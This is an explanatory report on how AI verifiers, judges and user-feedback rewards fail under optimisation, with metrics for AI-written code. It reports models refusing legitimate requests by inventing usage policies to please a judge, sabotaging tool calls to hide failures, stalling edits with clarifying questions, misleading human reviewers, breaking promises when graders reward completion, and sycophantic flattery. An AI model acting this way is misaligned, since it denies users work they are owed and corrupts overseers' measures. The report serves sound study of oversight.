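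The 2022 paper found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on the gain in a simplified model where the quality of answers follows a normal distribution:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread in quality, K the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original system can't raise the limit and risks overoptimisation. More data raises the limit only slowly, since doubling the limit set by the data requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power.

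They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels. These tests used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether the formula holds for actual training.

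All this work uses another model as the ground truth. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) instead used mathematics problems with known answers. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to satisfy a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. They used the answer key only to measure the results. The reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones fell steadily. This correlation is the ρ that determines how many human labels a verifier's verdicts are equivalent to, so a calibration from the start of training would have overstated the judge's value by the end.

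A falling correlation doesn't by itself prove that quality has fallen, because training can improve the work while making the verifier less useful. In the running example, the verifier catches 1,200 of 2,000 defects. Suppose training fixes half of those 1,200 defects and makes the other half undetectable. Quality rises from 80% to 86%, but the verifier now catches none of the 1,400 remaining defects, and its J falls from 0.56 to −0.04. In the DeepMind experiment, though, accuracy also declined.

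Kenton and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a critic that argued against each solution before the judge decided. The same model learned both roles. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the answer key. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak, which matters when a team has no answer key for deciding when to stop training. The critiques needed a length limit. In early trials without one, they grew longer and longer, and the critic won almost every case because the judge favoured length.

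Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, exposed a more basic weakness of the gold-model design. They trained smaller judges to imitate a gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Systems trained against judges that scored immediately showed the familiar rise and fall in gold scores. Systems trained against judges that reasoned before scoring achieved very high gold scores.

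By the standard of the 2022 design, that was a success. But the model had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and add an assessment praising the refusal. The gold judge rated these answers highly, and so did GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, although reading a few of them would have revealed the problem. On that benchmark's creative writing tasks, a small Llama model trained this way beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

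The two kinds of judge had agreed with the gold judge to a fairly similar degree on a fixed set of answers, but training against them produced very different systems. Good calibration on existing outputs is therefore weak evidence that a verifier will work as a training reward.

### A generator that judges its own pictures

The judge can also be part of the system it judges. Some image generators include a component for understanding pictures, which developers can use to score the generator's images cheaply. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) studied what happens when such a generator trains on its own scores. They define capture as a rise in the system's own score while independently measured quality falls.

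Their main experiment used a generator called Scale-RAE and two kinds of verifier. A semantic verifier scored whether a picture matched its prompt, while a denoising verifier added noise to a picture and scored how well the model could undo it. They tested each verifier with frozen weights and with weights shared with the generator. In the shared case, training the generator also changed the verifier. They ran each combination five times and measured quality on GenEval, an automated benchmark of whether pictures show what the prompt asked for.

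| Verifier | Weights | Change in GenEval (points) |
|---|---|---:|
| Semantic | Frozen | −7.6 |
| Semantic | Shared | −9.4 |
| Denoising | Frozen | −0.3 |
| Denoising | Shared | −0.2 |

In all five runs, scores from the frozen semantic verifier rose while those from outside scorers fell. The generator had found pictures that the verifier overrated. They still looked coherent and varied, but they departed from the prompt. For example, a white truck became a van. Someone who looked at the pictures without checking the prompts could easily have missed the decline.

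Sharing weights added a second problem, which was that training the generator made the verifier less accurate. Chen and Pan assembled a fixed set of good and bad pictures before training and had the verifier rank them throughout. The frozen verifier ranked the good picture above the bad one 81% of the time throughout training, while the shared verifier's rate fell to 63%. The denoising runs lost variety but hardly any prompt accuracy, so self-scoring alone doesn't explain the losses.

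The frozen verifier also became stale as the generator's pictures changed during training. The rank correlation between its scores and those of the outside scorers fell from 0.76 to 0.18. The researchers then updated the verifier every 2,000 training steps on the generator's current pictures, using the verifier's own labels, and froze it again after each update. Agreement recovered each time and then decayed, and over five rounds its peak fell from 0.50 to 0.19. The verifier could not use its own labels to identify the pictures it was overrating.

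Refreshing the reward model works better when the new labels come from an outside source. The 2022 curve implies that splitting training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β·d·log k to the final gold score if α and β stay constant. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining with labels from a gold model. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and some overoptimisation remained.

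Chen and Pan's fix updates the verifier alongside the generator for the first 250 steps, then freezes it. The verifier scores each picture at several levels of added noise, which makes it harder to get a high score by exploiting one weakness. An outside panel scores about 1 in 16 pictures, and its scores replace the verifier's for those pictures. To choose them, the method keeps updating a copy of the verifier and looks for pictures that the copy scores higher than the frozen version does. It also uses the panel's scores to correct the rewards for the other pictures.

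The table gives GenEval scores for Scale-RAE and a second generator, Show-o2:

| Source of the training reward | Scale-RAE | Show-o2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| No training | 49.5 | 73.0 |
| Locked verifier only | 44.9 | 69.4 |
| Outside panel on every picture | 51.5 | 74.3 |
| Separate prompt-matching judge on every picture | 56.0 | 76.8 |
| Full repair, with the panel on 1 in 16 | 60.2 | 79.2 |

Locking the verifier was not enough, and using the outside panel on every picture was far from the best option. On Scale-RAE, doing so raised the panel's own score about four times as much as the repair did, but improved GenEval much less. The panel's scorers were also proxies, and the generator could overoptimise them.

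Those three scorers are models of human preference, so the drop from 0.76 to 0.18 shows declining agreement with other models. Agreement with people may have fallen by more or by less. The 1-in-16 sample also can't be used to estimate average quality, because the method deliberately picks suspicious pictures.

### Learning to side with the grader

The systems described so far found flaws in a measure by trial and error. A more capable system could infer what its grader rewards and optimize for that directly, which is the adversarial case that the 2022 experiments could not capture. This strategy is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards good work, a system optimizing for the grader's approval behaves like one optimizing for the task itself.

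In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model was following its grader or its company's leaders by changing what it believed each of them wanted. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and company leaders who wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If both copies follow the grader, respect for the leaders can't explain their behaviour.

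A team from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after learning from documents that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time after learning that it rewarded honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time. Before it saw any documents, the late version also broke the promise nearly 87% of the time, so it was mostly honest only when it believed that honesty would score well.

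The pattern extended to harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions increasingly followed what the grader supposedly preferred over what users or company leaders wanted or European law required. When the documents described a conflict between two authorities other than the grader, the results changed comparatively little over training. This makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents.

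Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen a model's tendency to shift towards the grader's preference. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks where it learned to edit the tests. On one choice of coding style, this version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Similar training increased the shift much less in Kimi K2.5, from 2 to 15 points.

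The evidence for growth during ordinary training comes from a single run, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on invented documents may also have had side effects. But if a system does behave this way, a verifier's error rates on work the system expects someone to grade may not apply to work it expects nobody to check.

### Training that makes human reviewers err

Human verdicts can also become less reliable when systems are trained against them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to solve programming problems. Paid evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. The researchers knew the correct verdicts from the dataset's answer key and a full set of tests.

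Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed correctness. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose sharply:

| Task and training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preference model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

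In the first row, the human reviewers' specificity fell from 0.59 to 0.35. They were trying just as hard, using the full three minutes on questions both before and after the model was trained and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained model's wrong answers quoted more convincing evidence, some of it invented. Its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test the reviewers wrote.

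In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in this training setup. The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, by GPT-4o's assessment. The reward models received none of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general preference model, using a newer Llama model, reasoning before each answer, and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and reward and accuracy no longer conflicted. When they withheld the story text, as the original code had, and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn, but does not fully explain the original result. They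 did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain on the other two setups, although the original code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

The human measurements show that reviewers can become much worse at spotting errors after a system has learned to sound convincing, but they are poor evidence that this usually happens when the reward model has the information it needs. Ordinary product feedback can create a similar incentive, as the sycophantic GPT-4o update showed.

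### Selection and training as sources of pressure

A system can be optimized against a measure without changing a model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that rewrote the instructions for an LLM judge of code quality and kept whichever version produced ratings closest to a reference set. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without ratings, and the software filled in 3 out of 5 for each missing rating. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system adopted the broken instructions. This is one engineer's account of an early prototype, but it shows that a search can exploit faults in the surrounding software as well as in the judge.

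Selection can use only what a system already produces. Suppose one answer in 100,000 contains a trick that fools the verifier completely. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers would select the trick on about 16 of every 100,000 requests. Reinforcement learning could find the trick once and keep making it more likely until the system used it routinely, even in outputs that nobody scores. Selection among answers has no effect once the team stops selecting, but a search over prompts is closer to training because each winning prompt becomes the starting point for the next.

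In the 2022 experiments, reinforcement learning moved the system much further from its starting point than selection did, but that doesn't make selection safer for the same improvement in proxy score. The relationship between proxy and gold scores was similar for both methods. Reinforcement learning initially needed a larger rise in the proxy score to achieve the same gold score, but its gold score then reached a higher peak.

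Some of the image results apply only to systems in which the generator and its judge share weights, since training the generator can't change a judge that is a separate model or a test suite. The losses under a frozen verifier are more general, since similar losses appeared in written answers and mathematics. Their size depends on the verifier, the task and the amount of optimisation, so a team can't assume that its own system will lose 7.6 points or peak at a particular KL divergence. The 2022 finding that larger systems overoptimise no more than smaller ones is especially risky to extend to current agents, because it rests on only two model sizes.

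A company that buys a model and only monitors its outputs does not itself train the model against the verifier. But the developer may already have trained the model against similar tests or judges, and staff who keep adjusting prompts until the rejection rate falls are also optimising against the verifier.

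## Verifiers and user reactions in deployed products

Companies that run AI products rarely have correct answers to check outputs against. But they do have records of what happened after the AI produced an output, such as whether an engineer changed the code after an automated comment, whether a user kept an edit or complained about it, and whether an experiment ran. OpenAI and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, have both described how they turn such records into measures of quality, and cases where those measures went wrong.

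### When a review comment is worth making

OpenAI trained its Codex coding model to review code as well as write it. The reviewer reads a pull request, searches the rest of the repository, runs code and comments on the problems it finds. Trębacz and colleagues, who built it, want the benefit of each comment to outweigh its cost. They express the net benefit as:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

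The team doesn't put numbers on the costs. Suppose a bug would take an engineer 60 minutes to deal with later, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does harm equivalent to losing another 5 minutes. The comment is then worth making if the chance that it is right exceeds (10 + 5) / (60 + 5), or 23%. If the problem is a typo that would take only 5 minutes to deal with later, the comment isn't worth making even if it is certain to be right. This fits the team's view that a correct comment about style can do more harm than good.

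Checking can take much longer than 10 minutes. In a talk about the reviewer, Trębacz described dismissing a comment as wrong and finding out only after an hour of investigation that it was right. If checking takes an hour, even a comment certain to be right about the 60-minute bug would save no time overall.

The team prioritized precision (the share of comments that are right) over recall (the share of real problems that the reviewer flags). They accepted a modest loss of recall because developers bypass a tool that is slow or noisy, and it can't catch problems if they don't use it. Developers can still adjust the balance through written instructions, from reporting only the most critical problems to reporting everything.

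People evaluated AI reviews of recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 could see only the changed lines, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could see the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review helped further.

Favouring precision makes sense for a product, but it can make the verifier's verdicts a worse proxy. In the running example, 79% of the verifier's 1,520 rejections are right. Suppose a team makes it more cautious, so that it rejects only 600 outputs, 570 of them correctly. Precision rises to 95%, and engineers would probably like it better. But it now misses 1,430 of the 2,000 defects instead of 800, and J falls from 0.56 to 0.28. Of the outputs it accepts, 15% are defective, up from 9.4%. Even with unlimited verdicts, 500 human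 labels would now estimate the defect rate only as accurately as at most about 645 human labels alone, compared with 819 before.

### Is the reviewer losing its grip?

The same underlying model writes Codex's code and reviews it. Trębacz and colleagues expect its skill at both to grow together, but they worry that it could learn to write code with problems that its own reviews miss. They know of no clean way to measure this directly, so they compare how often the reviewer finds problems worth fixing in AI-written and human-written code.

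The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex's cloud version. Authors changed their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. The team concluded that the reviewer was similarly effective on both, which suggested that oversight was not meaningfully weakening. They acknowledged "distribution bias" in the comparison. For example, people may give Codex different work from what they do themselves, so the two sets of changes could contain different numbers and kinds of bugs.

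Matching the two sets of tasks would remove that bias but not the harder problem that a falling edit rate could mean either that oversight is failing or that the code is improving. Suppose every commented pull request gets one comment and authors edit exactly when the comment is right. Then 100 AI-written changes draw 36 comments, about 17 of them right. If Codex learned to hide half of those 17 bugs from the reviewer, about 28 comments would remain and the edit rate would fall to about 30%. The rate would fall by the same amount if Codex stopped writing those bugs.

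The team also gives no comment rate for human-written changes. Under the same assumptions, comments lead to edits on about 17% of AI-written changes. The figure for human-written changes would be the same if the reviewer commented on 31% of them, and would rise or fall with the comment rate. The team set out to compare how often the reviewer finds something useful in a change, which can't be determined from the edit rate per comment alone.

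The seven-point gap has several other possible explanations:

- Engineers may run the reviewer on AI-written code before they open the pull request. Many OpenAI engineers already run it before submitting changes. Any bugs they fix at that stage never reach the published figures, and a larger share of the remaining comments will be wrong.
- The person who launched the agent may not know the code well enough to recognise a correct comment.
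- AI-written changes may more often be experiments that the author abandons, along with any comments on them.
- Authors may apply comments without judging them. OpenAI's engineers often use Codex to make the edits, so an author can pass a comment straight back to the model and accept whatever it changes.

Unthinking edits matter most when the edit rate is used to detect weakening oversight, because they keep the rate high after people have stopped paying attention. If 30% of authors apply every comment and the rest edit only when the comment is right, an edit rate of 46% means that only 23% of the comments were right. If instead nobody applies a wrong comment, but authors skip 40% of the right ones because they are busy or plan to fix the problem later, the same edit rate means that 77% were right. OpenAI could measure unthinking edits by planting a few comments it knows to be wrong, though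 it would have to keep the resulting edits out of its products.

OpenAI hired very experienced software engineers to judge the comments, but Trębacz found that even they struggled to tell whether a comment on somebody else's code was correct. That was one reason for relying on reactions from the people who own the code. More than 80% of those reactions are positive, but this figure covers only comments that somebody reacted to.

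In a separate experiment that gives more direct evidence, Trębacz and colleagues took problems that an earlier reviewer had found in OpenAI's own code and that the people who wrote the changes had confirmed. They ran the newer reviewer on these problems with different limits on computation. Even when it used only a small fraction of the computation that had gone into writing the code, it found a large share of the known serious problems. Extra computation mostly reduced false alarms.

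However, recall was consistently higher on human-written code, and it fell faster on AI-written code as the budget shrank. The team suggests that AI-written code may be harder to verify. Whatever the cause, a company that cuts its review budget to keep up with a large volume of AI-written code would lose the most recall on that code, and an average over all code would partly hide the loss.

Even this experiment measures recall only on bugs that somebody has already found. If the earlier reviewer found half of all serious bugs and the newer one finds 90% of those, the newer one is only known to find at least 45% of the total. The rest may include bugs that successive versions all miss. The experiment also can't count new bugs that the newer reviewer reports, because somebody would first have to check whether they are real.

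OpenAI's automated reviewer now checks every pull request in the company's internal repositories, and Trębacz has seen people begin to rely on it. The risk is that they treat approval as proof that code is safe to deploy. The team tracks how many problems still get through and so far considers the effect of this reliance small. Trębacz also warned that relying on such figures could lead the team to focus on what it can measure rather than on the worst cases. A rare catastrophic bug would hardly change a rate based on thousands of ordinary comments.

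### Success rates on OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI has also tried to measure whether agents complete whole tasks for its researchers, such as building a dataset or finding out why a training run failed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an "agentic classifier" (an AI agent that examines and labels records of work) to judge whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long each would have taken a person.

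From January to July, success rates generally rose across several of these groups. The rates cover only tasks for which OpenAI could find a ground-truth outcome, and the company's charts omit any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Counting only tasks with clear outcomes makes each verdict more trustworthy but the overall rate harder to interpret. Suppose researchers hand over 1,000 tasks, and the classifier finds clear outcomes for 600 of them, including 360 successes, for a reported rate of 60%. The true rate is 36% if all the other tasks failed and 76% if they all succeeded. OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks it left out, so readers can't calculate this range for the real figures.

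The bias could raise the reported rate, if researchers give up on hopeless sessions without leaving a clear record of failure, or lower it, if they act on an agent's good advice without leaving a clear record of success. Tasks with checkable outcomes also tend to be well defined, so the rate is weak evidence about open-ended research.

The successes also include tasks where people helped. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. If agents succeeded on 60% of the tasks in that group, they succeeded without help on fewer than 30%.

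In its next report, in November, OpenAI counted successes achieved without human intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI had updated its method for this comparison, so these figures don't continue the September series.

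OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed the types of task they give to agents. Success rates differ enough between types for such a change to noticeably affect the overall rate. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. An even mix of the two would give an overall rate of 52%. If monitoring grew to 80% of the mix, the rate would rise to 68% without any improvement in the agents.

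A shift between those two types alone could explain a rise from 25% to 46% only if monitoring grew from none of the mix to 39% of it. But researchers also learn which jobs of each type suit an agent, and sorting tasks by type would not remove that effect. Task choice can also bias the success rate downward. OpenAI's September data suggested that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level work, which would hold the overall rate down. Comparing tasks of similar length corrects for part of this, as long as the time estimates stay consistent.

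The classifier's accuracy is unknown outside OpenAI. The company described success measures as complex to develop and validate, and its September report did not compare the classifier's labels with human ones. But the classifier labelled only 13% of the longer tasks as unaided successes in March, so unless it was worse than random, it gave that label to at most about 13% of the tasks that really failed or needed help. By October that limit had risen to 35%. If agents' failures had become harder to spot, some of the rise in labelled successes could be false.

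Researchers' own opinions are favourable but mixed. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in the same report. The median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months, yet interviewees criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". A tool can be extremely valuable even if much of its work needs correcting, so how much people would give up for it is a poor measure of its defect rate.

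### Training on what users do

Cursor uses its customers' reactions as a reward for training its coding model, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor serves the current version to users, collects billions of tokens from their interactions, converts their responses into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs automated tests to catch serious regressions and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

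Real user reactions are useful because Cursor can simulate a programmer's computer fairly well, but simulating the programmer is much harder, and any mistake in the simulation carries over into training. Cursor keeps the cycle short because rewards from an older version's behaviour might encourage a habit that is no longer useful, which would increase the risk of overoptimisation.

Cursor tested the new training by giving different users different versions of Composer 1.5. With it, the measure of edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses became 10.3% faster.

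If Cursor assigned users at random, this kind of test is good evidence that the update caused the changes, but weaker evidence about code quality. Users may complain less because they wait less, and they may keep an edit because they haven't noticed its faults. Cursor also derives its training rewards from these kinds of user response, so training should improve these measures somewhat even if the code is no better. Jackson and colleagues give no confidence intervals or baseline rates, and do not make clear whether the percentages are relative changes or percentage points.

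The same team reports two ways Composer learned to avoid bad scores. To read a file or run a command, Composer has to issue a tool call, which is an instruction in a valid format. Cursor originally threw out any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to issue invalid ones on tasks where it was likely to fail, and those failures never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid tool calls as failures.

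Suppose Composer would succeed on 80 of 100 tasks. If it breaks its tool calls on 10 of the 20 it would fail, those 10 drop out of the records, and its recorded success rate rises from 80% to 89% (80 of 90) with no benefit to users. Any measure that leaves out unclear cases has the same weakness. OpenAI's research-task measure leaves out uncertain outcomes, so a model trained on it could benefit from making its failures hard to classify, although OpenAI does not describe using it as a reward.

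The other trick was harder to recognise as a fault, because asking the user a clarifying question is often the right thing to do. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose points for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking more. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the share of responses containing edits was declining, and changed the reward. Without that change, the share would have fallen steeply.

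Here the share of edits that users keep would have risen while the product got worse. For example, users might keep 63 of 70 easy edits and 15 of 30 hard ones, or 78% overall. If Composer instead answered every hard request with a question, users would keep 90% of its edits but get only 63 useful edits instead of 78. Cursor could see the problem because it also tracked how often Composer made edits.

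Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in a live product than in a simulation, because real users who are trying to get something done will notice, and each attempt then serves as a bug report. This is plausible for failures that get in the user's way, but much less convincing for failures that the user enjoys or can't detect within the hour or so it typically takes Cursor to receive feedback.

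### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o had a fault that many users enjoyed, at least at first. The new version flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's system prompt as a temporary fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

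The update added thumbs ratings as a reward, made better use of memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI writes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the ratings to see how much of the problem would disappear.

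OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it, and most of the results were reassuring:

| Check | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat and personality, among others | Generally good |
| Trial with a small group of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt in use | Some said it felt slightly off |
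| Sycophancy evaluation | Not part of the launch process | None |

The user trial was not a fully independent check on the training, because OpenAI had trained the model to earn good ratings and then counted good ratings to decide whether the training had worked. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, the training reward and the trial will both overrate flattering responses.

The expert testers came closest to giving a human verdict in the sense used here, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, although it had come up in earlier internal discussions. Some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' vague unease and positive metrics, and it later said that going with the metrics was the wrong decision.

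User reactions also helped expose the mistake. After the release, OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and changed its mind within two days. Feedback can therefore reveal a fault when staff read it without deciding in advance what to look for, even if average thumbs ratings have just misled the same company.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This weighting should help with flattery that people grow tired of, but not with wrong answers that users never discover or flattery that they go on enjoying.

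### How far to trust a company's own figures

Admissions of failure are the most convincing part of these accounts. Cursor had little to gain from inventing a model that sabotages its own tool calls, and one real case proves that training on user reactions can produce this behaviour. It doesn't show how common the behaviour is, because companies report only the tricks they notice and choose to disclose, and Cursor may have missed or withheld others besides the two it reported.

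Simple counts, such as the share of comments followed by an edit, are probably accurate as counts, and they can show a change in behaviour if the company keeps its definitions fixed. They are harder to rely on as measures of quality, because neither OpenAI nor Cursor has published error rates for these signals against careful human verdicts. A "success" in a research-task report is therefore a task that the classifier accepted, whether or not a careful human reviewer would agree.

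Companies also choose which measures to publish. OpenAI announced in its September report that it had met its own goal of building an automated research intern. Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set and defined the goal, taken the measurements and published the result. That is a fair criticism of the announcement, but it doesn't show that the measurements are wrong. OpenAI called its measurement efforts preliminary and has proposed requiring AI companies to report such progress publicly.

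Public reporting alone would not make companies comparable. The Rundown AI notes that Anthropic reported Claude leading 26% of its AI research and development work in August. "Leading" meant completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weighted the tasks by human working time and relied partly on Claude's own ratings. Comparing this figure with OpenAI's 46% would not show whose agents are better, because Anthropic's figure is a share of all the work and OpenAI's is a success rate on delegated tasks.

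Outside assessors can help if they can see the evidence. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's progress in autumn 2026. It estimated that the company's benchmark scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But this was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take part of the conclusion on trust.

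Outsiders can check quality much more thoroughly when a company publishes the outputs themselves. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated mathematical results, which anyone with the right training could examine. The next day, the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Nobody outside OpenAI can examine the research sessions behind its success rates in the same way.

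## Rework, reverts and survival of AI-written code

Code repositories record every accepted change, so researchers can follow AI-written code for months and count how often somebody later corrected, removed or rewrote it. Most of these counts come from public projects, where outsiders can repeat them. Studies of much the same code disagree about whether it lasts as long as human code, in large part because they count differently.

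### What counts as rework

Researchers use several counts, and each captures something different:

- Follow-up edits are any later changes to the same lines or files. They include bug fixes, but also new features and tidying.
- A verified fix is a later change that a person or an LLM judge has read and confirmed as a repair of the earlier one.
- For reverts, researchers usually search the messages that programmers attach to commits (recorded sets of changes).
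- Line survival is the share of added lines that nobody has changed or deleted after a given time. The analytics company GitClear tracks a short version called churn, the share of lines that somebody reverts or updates within two weeks.
- The rework rate used by DORA, a long-running research programme on software teams, is the share of deployments that a team had not planned but made to fix a problem in the live product.

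The first two counts can differ widely. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 4,505 merged pull requests from Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Devin for 30 days each. For 22.9% of them, a later pull request labelled "fix" edited one of the same files. An LLM judge then read each pair to decide whether the later change repaired the earlier one, and the share fell to 4.5%. A person rechecked a sample and agreed with 90% of the fixes the judge had confirmed. Counting matching files would therefore have overstated the need for repairs about fivefold.

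A different weakness of DORA's rate is that it depends on how often a team deploys. Suppose a team makes 100 deployments in a quarter, 10 of them urgent repairs. With AI agents, it makes 300, 20 of them urgent repairs. Its rework rate falls from 10% to 6.7%, even though its users ran into twice as many problems.

### Survival curves and hazard ratios

Line survival is awkward to measure because researchers can't observe every line for the same length of time. In a study that ends in July, a line merged in January has had months to change, while one merged in June has had only weeks. Survival analysis handles this by counting each line only for as long as researchers observe it.

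Suppose a study starts with 1,000 lines and programmers change 50 of them in the first month, so 95% survive. Of the remaining 950 lines, 350 were merged too late to be followed for a second month. Programmers change 30 of the other 600 in the second month, so 95% of those survive. The estimated two-month survival is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, whereas counting 80 changed lines out of 1,000 would give 92%. Plotting the estimated survival over time gives a survival curve.

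A hazard ratio compares two groups in a single number. If programmers change 1 in 1,000 of the surviving human lines on a given day, a hazard ratio of 0.8 means they change 0.8 in 1,000 of the surviving agent lines. Below 1, agent code lasts longer, and above 1 it changes sooner. If the ratio stays constant:

surviving share of agent lines = (surviving share of human lines)^(hazard ratio)

If 25% of human-written lines change within some period, a ratio of 0.8 means that 21% of agent-written lines do, and a ratio of 1.5 means that 35% do.

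### One dataset, 88 analyses

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) is the most thorough test of these methods. The researchers followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects, each for at least five months, until the end of 2025. They grouped Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code as "human-supervised" and classed only Devin as fully autonomous. They compared the agents' code with pull requests by people in the same set of projects.

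The researchers identified nine choices that such a study has to make:

- how to follow a line as the code around it moves
- which files to leave out
- whether to count lines, blocks of lines, files or pull requests
- what counts as a modification
- how to work out the reason for it
- whether to compare code within each project or across all of them
- how to calculate the uncertainty
- how long to follow the code
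- how to tell whether a person or an agent made the later change

They combined the choices that affect survival into 88 analyses, 44 for each group of agents.

Some measurement choices were mistakes. One common method tracks a line by its number, which shifts whenever somebody inserts code above it. In a hand-checked sample, only 36% of the modifications that this method reported were real, compared with 99% for a method that follows the line itself. Including third-party and machine-generated files was just as misleading, because it raised the share of human-written lines that changed from 25.0% to 46.5%. Most of the difference came from one bundled file in a human pull request, so the comparison was measuring how often a project rebuilt its output.

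Other choices are all defensible, but they measure different things. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), an earlier paper on the same code, gives an example in which one pull request adds 10,000 lines that somebody soon reformats, and 99 others add 10 lines each that nobody touches. The share of code that changed is 91% if every line counts equally and 1% if every pull request does.

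Devin's code has exactly this problem. A single pull request supplied 41.7% of all its lines, and only 4.8% of those lines changed. The table shows how the hazard ratios move when the comparison runs across all projects:

| What the analysis counts | Devin | Human-supervised agents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every line equally | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Every pull request equally | 1.19 | 0.72 |
| Every block of added lines equally | 1.56 | 0.83 |
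| A capped sample of lines per pull request | 1.29 | 0.67 |
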